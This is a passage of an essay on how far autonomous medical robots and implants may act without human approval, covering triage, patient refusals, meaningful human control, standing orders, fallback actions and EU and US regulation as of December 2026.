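| Fixed rules miss unforeseen cases | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong, but a person usually has time to judge |
| Machines are not moral agents | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Nobody is answerable | Weak if someone accepts liability in advance | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
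| Patients are owed a human decision | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Surprises call for precaution | Strong if a surgeon can respond in time | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

The case for letting a machine decide is strongest when it would rescue a single patient. The same person bears the risk and receives the benefit, and almost everyone agrees on the goal. An implant or robot can pursue that goal without being a moral agent. A human doesn't have to approve the action if nobody can respond in time, the patient isn't known to have refused, and tests show that the machine does more good than waiting would. The last condition rules out a robot surgeon that has succeeded only on organs outside the body, however urgent the injury.

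When a robot must choose between patients, rescuing one leaves another worse off. Hutler and colleagues compare robots with search-and-rescue dogs. People rely on a dog's handler, not the dog, to judge whether to save the person more likely to survive the next few hours or the one with more years to live. A robot without a handler could still follow a priority that people had set in advance, such as first treating the most urgent casualty who can be saved.

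That priority may have to be stricter for robots than for people. Few would blame a mother at the scene of a crash for helping her own child first, but a hospital's robot has no such ties, and the hospital owes the same care to everyone. People may also excuse a medic who chooses badly out of fear, whereas the robot's designers chose in safety and with time to think.

Whoever sets a fixed priority will still miss some cases. One of the less urgent casualties might be the only doctor for miles, who could save several others after a minute's treatment. Scheutz and Malle's argument for moral reasoning is most persuasive in such cases, but people are also least likely to agree on what the robot should conclude in them. If no medic can be reached, it seems safer to let the robot apply the agreed priority, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong, than to let it invent a new one.

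A robot may save more people than a human medic would, but it will not always save the same people. If it cuts deaths in a disaster from ten to seven, the seven who die may include someone the medic would have treated first. That person had no stronger claim to rescue than the others, so their death is not a reason to reject the robot. But their family is owed an explanation of which priorities the robot followed and who approved those priorities.

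When a competent patient refuses treatment, a human has already made the decision. Neither the machine's medical accuracy nor a lack of time justifies overriding it. The refusal still counts if the patient later loses consciousness.

The hard cases are refusals that may not be valid because the patient is confused, drugged or panicking. A nurse can ask questions, try a different explanation or fetch a relative, and can tell from the answers whether the patient understands. A robot that can't do this reliably should not use force. It could keep talking, call for help, and prepare to act if the patient becomes unconscious without having made a valid refusal. Some patients would die who might have been saved, which is a serious harm, but the opposite policy would let a machine restrain frightened people based on its own guess about their state of mind.

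A small and mostly reversible intervention is easier to justify than force. If somebody cancels the naloxone implant's warning but the patient's oxygen keeps falling, it might be reasonable for the implant to warn again and then release a dose, provided the patient agreed to that rule when the surgeon fitted the device.

**Ending treatment.** Switching off life support is irreversible, and doctors and relatives usually have time to discuss it. Delay rarely kills the patient, so the main argument for letting a machine decide does not apply. A machine can still help by prompting the discussion. For example, a defibrillator that detected repeated shocks or a worsening heart could alert a doctor to ask whether the patient wants the shocks turned off.

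Scarcity can make the decision to stop treatment urgent. Suppose a robot is giving chest compressions to a man whose heart has stopped, and a woman beside him begins to bleed heavily from the leg. No medic is within reach. If the robot continues, the woman may die of a wound that a tourniquet would control, but if it stops, the man will almost certainly die. The robot has to choose between patients as well as decide whether to end treatment. Human rescuers already face this choice in disasters, and they usually have a protocol for when to stop. The robot should have one too, written by people who have had to make that choice.

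## How can humans keep control when they cannot step in?

People can control a decision they won't be there to make by setting a protocol in advance, such as one for when a robot should stop chest compressions. They can also limit where the robot works, record what a patient wants, choose what the robot does when nobody answers its call, and take away its authority if it performs badly. The best-developed standard for judging whether these measures give people real control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons.

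### Tracking and tracing

Many people in that debate agreed that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" before they agreed on what the phrase meant. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Neither condition requires a person to be present when the machine acts.

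The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. One test is to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. A robot that tracks the reasons for using a tourniquet puts one on a heavily bleeding leg, but would not if the leg were only bruised or the patient had refused. Choosing correctly in familiar cases does not show that a robot tracks these reasons. If every badly wounded person in its training pictures lay on a stretcher, it might have learned to recognise stretchers, and could fail to treat a casualty on the ground.

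The condition applies to the whole system, including the people in it. An implanted defibrillator can't track a dying patient's wishes by itself, but the device and clinic together can if staff reliably ask patients what they want and turn off unwanted shocks in time.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Control can fail here even if everyone means well. For example, engineers may know that a robot sometimes mistakes old scars for wounds, but assume that doctors will decide when to use it. The doctors may accept that responsibility without knowing about this error.

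The definition doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. A patient, a medic and a hospital may want different things, so someone has to decide this for each use. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a hospital could have complete control over a robot it programmed to treat insured patients first.

### Turning the conditions into requirements

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) turns these ideas into principles for engineers. It distinguishes proximal control, which people close to the machine exercise while it operates, from distal control, which designers, regulators and society exercise from further away and usually over a longer time. When a robot loses its connection, distal control may be the only kind humans still have.

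Calvert also discusses three policies that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed for weapons. Under boxed autonomy, a person sets limits beforehand, and the machine operates within them. Under denied autonomy, a person controls every critical event. Under supervised autonomy, a person watches throughout and intervenes when necessary. If nobody can reach the robot, only boxed autonomy still works, so the limits have to be good enough to replace both control and supervision.

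According to Calvert, healthcare has no explicit framework for meaningful human control because a human is always clearly in charge. That is true of surgical robots that copy a surgeon's movements, but not of defibrillators, and it would not be true of the robot that DARPA wants from its MASH programme. Once a surgeon only chooses a task or approves a plan, the robot has to respond by itself to events that would have changed the surgeon's mind. The two conditions could then become requirements that a hospital can test:

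| Condition | Possible requirement for a surgical robot |
|---|---|
| Tracking the injury | The robot stops advancing if the vessel in front of it doesn't match the plan |
| Tracking the patient's wishes | A recorded refusal blocks the procedure |
| Tracing to someone who understands | The responsible surgeon correctly predicts what the robot will do in a set of simulated failures |
| Tracing to someone who accepts responsibility | That surgeon has agreed to the role and can refuse to use the robot |

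Failures would be especially hard to predict in a robot such as SRT-H, which learned gallbladder surgery from recordings and has no written rule for when to let go of a duct.

*Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) describes a design closer to denied autonomy. The robot, which exists only as a concept, would move through the womb by itself to remove growths or block the fallopian tubes. A doctor would have to approve every irreversible step and could pause, redirect, abort or retrieve the robot at any time. This works when a growth can wait for the doctor's answer, but the delay can irreversibly harm a bleeding casualty.

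### Before the emergency

The firmest limits are physical. A robot without a blade can't open an abdomen, even if its software selects that action, and a robot that stays at a rescue post won't have to treat anyone on a moving boat. Such limits reduce the number of unfamiliar situations the robot faces, but they prevent it from helping some patients.

Paramedics offer a useful model for granting authority within those limits. In the United States, the doctor who directs an ambulance service can sign standing orders, which let crews give certain treatments without calling a doctor first. In 2017, Congress confirmed that these orders can cover controlled drugs, including opioid painkillers. The doctor decides how to treat a type of patient, and the crew works out whether each patient is of that type.

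A robot may not notice when an order doesn't fit the situation, as a good crew would, so its orders need to state more explicitly which signs must be present, which rule the treatment out, and how hard the robot must try to reach a doctor. Each order should also expire unless a doctor renews it. Otherwise it could stay in use after the evidence no longer supports it, as old defibrillator settings have.

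Patients can set limits too. In 1979, a Jehovah's Witness arrived unconscious at an Ontario hospital after a car crash, with a card in her purse on which she refused blood because of her faith. A doctor gave her a transfusion, which may well have saved her life. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 against him for battery. A robot that only checked electronic records would have missed the card, so a robot's orders for giving blood should include asking someone nearby to look for one, if there is time.

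Other choices, such as how many needless tourniquets to accept to avoid missing one dangerous wound, affect people whom nobody can ask individually. Potential patients should be able to read and challenge these choices before the robot enters service. US rules for emergency research set a precedent. Under strict limits, researchers may test treatments on patients with life-threatening conditions who cannot consent, but they must first consult the community and publicly disclose their plans. A rescue service could consult and disclose in the same way before introducing a robot.

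### During the emergency

A stop control lets a person nearby interrupt the robot, but stopping it can kill the patient. If the control cuts power to a clamp on an artery and the clamp opens, the artery bleeds again. Lifts avoid a similar danger with brakes that are held open by electricity, so springs close them when the power fails. A clamp could also be designed to stay shut without power. This approach wouldn't work for a robot giving chest compressions, because it helps the patient only while it is moving.

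Designers need to choose a fallback action for each step of a procedure. The robot should often respond differently to a lost connection than to a person pressing stop, because the person may have seen something the robot missed.

| What the robot is doing | If the connection fails | If someone presses stop |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing to cut | Does not begin, unless a standing order covers it | Does not begin |
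| Pressing on a wound | Keeps pressing and calls for help | Warns that bleeding may restart, then releases if the person confirms |
| Holding an artery shut | Keeps the clamp closed | Locks the clamp in place and detaches its arm |
| Giving chest compressions | Continues under its protocol | Pauses at once and prompts the person to take over |
| Blocking the aorta with a balloon | Deflates it gradually after a set time | Stops other movements but keeps to the same time limit |

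The balloon can stop bleeding in the abdomen by blocking the body's main artery, but it also cuts off blood to healthy organs below it, so no position is permanently safe. The designers have to set a time limit in advance, and a doctor has to approve it.

When time allows, the robot should escalate, which means passing the decision to someone with more authority. Meanwhile, it can continue treatment, for example by pressing on a wound and preparing the next instrument. If the first doctor doesn't answer, it could call a second. It should show the doctor the injury, propose one step and say how long the decision can wait. To avoid alarm fatigue, it should not ask about anything that a standing order already covers.

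### After the emergency

If nobody can correct a decision as it happens, people need to be able to reconstruct it later. The robot should log its images and sensor readings, its software version, the order that authorised the action, the options it rejected and every attempt to contact a person. If a language model helped make the choice, the log should also contain whatever investigators need to rerun the case.

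Reviewers should also examine cases in which the robot did not act. If a casualty died while the robot waited for approval, the log may contain no obvious mistake. If reviewers looked only at harmful actions, they would gradually make the robot too cautious.

The rescue service should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the robot's authority, and should be able to withdraw it for one action at a time. If the robot inserts balloons incorrectly, for example, the service should be able to stop it from doing that while still letting it apply tourniquets. If every robot runs the same software and one has a serious fault, the service should suspend the affected action in all of them until someone has investigated.

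A robot would need about 300 uses without a serious error to show, with 95% confidence, that it makes serious errors in less than 1% of uses. A rescue post that used the robot 20 times a year would take 15 years to reach that number, but 50 such posts could reach it in less than four months by sharing their records.

### A design for controlling bleeding

One hypothetical case is a robot at a mountain rescue post, two hours by road from the nearest operating theatre. Its job is to keep people with severe bleeding alive until a helicopter arrives. It has two arms, cameras, an ultrasound probe and a small supply of blood. A volunteer first-aider brings it to the casualty, and a trauma surgeon can watch through its cameras when the satellite connection works.

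The earlier model of asking or acting can help to decide when this robot should ask. Asking is worthwhile only if the answer comes within

t = ln((1 − h) / (1 − m)) / k

where m and h are the error rates of the robot and the surgeon, and k is the rate at which the chance of rescue falls. Suppose that half of the patients with a certain leg wound would die within five minutes, so k is about 0.14 per minute. If the robot errs 3% of the time and the surgeon 1%, asking is worthwhile only if the surgeon answers within nine seconds.

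Internal bleeding often allows more time. The Stockholm study's median of 127 minutes for deaths from abdominal bleeding corresponds to a k of about 0.0055. If the robot chooses the wrong procedure 10% of the time and the surgeon 2%, it is worth the robot waiting for the surgeon's answer if it comes within about 16 minutes. The error rates are invented, and the risk of death isn't constant, but the difference is large enough to justify separate rules.

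| Action | Authority | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Press on a wound, or put a tourniquet on a heavily bleeding limb | Acts alone | Continues |
| Pack a deep wound in the groin or armpit | Acts alone if pressure fails | Continues |
| Give blood | Must ask | Gives it after three minutes if blood pressure is dangerously low and the first-aider has found no refusal |
| Loosen a tourniquet | Must ask | Leaves it on and records the time |
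| Block the aorta with a balloon | Must ask | Does not insert it |
| Treat someone who is refusing | Not allowed | Keeps talking and calls for help |

The rule on tourniquets puts the patient's life before the limb. A tourniquet is usually safe for about two hours, but the patient could lose a leg if it stays on longer. The rule on balloons exists because the evidence that they help is weak. In a British trial published in 2023, 54% of emergency patients assigned to have the balloon available died within 90 days, compared with 42% of those assigned to standard care alone. The trial, with 90 patients, was too small to establish that the balloon caused the extra deaths, but it gives no reason to let a robot use one unsupervised.

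Suppose a falling rock has injured a climber's leg and abdomen. She is barely conscious and does not refuse help. The robot announces what it is doing and puts a tourniquet on her leg within a minute. After two minutes, the ultrasound shows fluid in her abdomen and her blood pressure is dangerously low. The robot calls the surgeon but cannot connect, so it tries a second doctor and asks the first-aider to look for a medical card. At five minutes, no doctor has answered and no card has been found, so it starts the transfusion.

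The connection returns at 14 minutes. The surgeon sees that the climber's blood pressure has recovered, decides against the balloon and sends the helicopter straight to a trauma centre. Under the model, a 12-minute delay would have taken away about 6% of her original chance of rescue if she had needed the balloon. If the connection had stayed down and her blood pressure had kept falling, the robot would still not have inserted one. She might then have died of bleeding that a balloon could have controlled. The service should admit this possibility publicly when it adopts the rule.

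The people responsible should agree on their roles before the robot enters service:

- The doctor who signs the standing orders answers for what they allow and forbid. If the climber had died without a balloon, this doctor would have to justify withholding that authority.
- The manufacturer answers if the robot breaks an order or its sensors don't work as promised.
- The rescue service answers for training, maintenance, and where it sends the robot.
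- The surgeon answers for decisions made with adequate images and enough time.
- The first-aider answers only for tasks they have trained for, such as positioning the robot, and not for failing to spot a surgical mistake.

The rescue service would also insure patients against harm that was nobody's fault, so an injured patient would not have to wait while the others argued over who was to blame. This arrangement narrows the responsibility gap, but it meets the tracing condition only if the doctor who signs the orders understands the robot. That doctor should therefore see the robot fail in simulations before signing.

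### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the AI Act, Europe's main rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output, and interrupt it so that it comes to "a halt in a safe state". The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

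Article 14 therefore requires oversight during use, and usually some way to intervene, but not approval of each action. Nobody can yet be sure how it would apply to a robot that has lost its connection. The first-aider could press the stop button, but may not understand the robot well enough to count as an effective overseer.

The rule does not yet apply to medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most devices with AI will count as high-risk because they need an outside assessment under EU device law. The obligations for these devices were due to start on 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that an amendment to the Act, in force since the summer, moves the date to 2 August 2028.

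The amendment could also narrow the obligations, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the European Commission limit requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equal or better protection. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this covers Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight, and the Commission must adopt the detailed measures by 2 August 2027. Current device law probably could not replace Article 14, because it has no general rule on human oversight.

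On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with six abstentions, to remove duplicate requirements for medical devices with AI. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December and would then have to negotiate with the member states. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members include companies that assess devices, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

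The EU's Medical Device Regulation already allows machines that act without human approval. Its highest risk class includes automated external defibrillators and other devices that diagnose and treat in a closed loop. Manufacturers must first make the design as safe as they can, then add protections such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. They therefore can't substitute an instruction to supervise the device for a safer fallback action. They must also report serious incidents, within ten days if a patient has died.

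Article 14 does not cover some machines. The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which probably includes the software in a conventional defibrillator. The Act also exempts systems built exclusively for military use, so it would not apply to a bleeding-control robot made only for soldiers.

The United States has no equivalent of Article 14 for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses each device according to its risks and intended use, and has authorised insulin systems that adjust doses every few minutes without the wearer approving each change. Its 2023 guidance on devices that adjust treatment automatically from a patient's measurements, such as some ventilators, discusses fallback modes and how users might respond to a failure. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must convince the FDA that its device is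 safe and effective.

Autonomous surgery would be a larger step. The FDA has said that current robotic surgical systems are not really robots, because they cannot operate without direct human control. The agency could require a surgeon's supervision as a condition for a particular device, but no general US rule requires a human to approve every action.

| Rules | Do they apply to medical devices now? | Must a human approve each action? | Must a human be able to intervene during use? |
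|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, from August 2028 | No | Generally yes, in a way that suits the risk and context |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | No | No general rule; depends on the device's risks |
| FDA device rules | Yes | No | No general rule; depends on the device and its conditions of approval |

Robots that keep learning after approval pose a further problem because, without limits on how they change, the doctor who signed a robot's standing orders might no longer understand the robot. In *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues call for new rules on such devices and want surgeons to remain the chief decision-makers. The FDA can already approve a plan for specified software changes in advance.

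### Can control in advance cover the unforeseen?

The main criticism of control in advance is that people can only plan for situations they have imagined. Suppose the mountain robot finds a man soaked in red hydraulic fluid after a machine has burst. It mistakes the fluid for blood and puts a tourniquet on his leg. The robot followed a sensible standing order, but nobody intended this result, so a critic could say that people controlled the rule but not the action.

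One option is for the robot to do less when a situation is unfamiliar. It could check for a wound before tightening a tourniquet, and call for help if its cameras and ultrasound gave conflicting readings. But this works only if the robot detects the unfamiliarity. If 2% of casualties involve something the designers did not anticipate, and the robot detects half of those cases, it will apply an unsuitable rule to one casualty in 100.

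How much that matters depends on the action. A needless tourniquet hurts, but a medic can remove it within the hour, whereas a needless operation could kill. The possibility of unforeseen cases is therefore a strong argument against letting the robot perform surgery alone, but a much weaker one against letting it put a tourniquet on a leg. Tracking helps explain the difference. Almost every reason for putting on a tourniquet concerns facts the robot can check on the spot, while the reasons for opening an abdomen include the patient's history, what other care is available, and how much risk the patient would accept.

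Paramedics also meet cases that their standing orders don't anticipate, but they can recognise that an order makes no sense, improvise and justify the decision afterwards. A robot without that ability will sometimes fail a patient whom a person would have saved. That is a good reason to send a paramedic when one can arrive in time, but a paramedic can't help a casualty who will bleed to death before anyone gets there.
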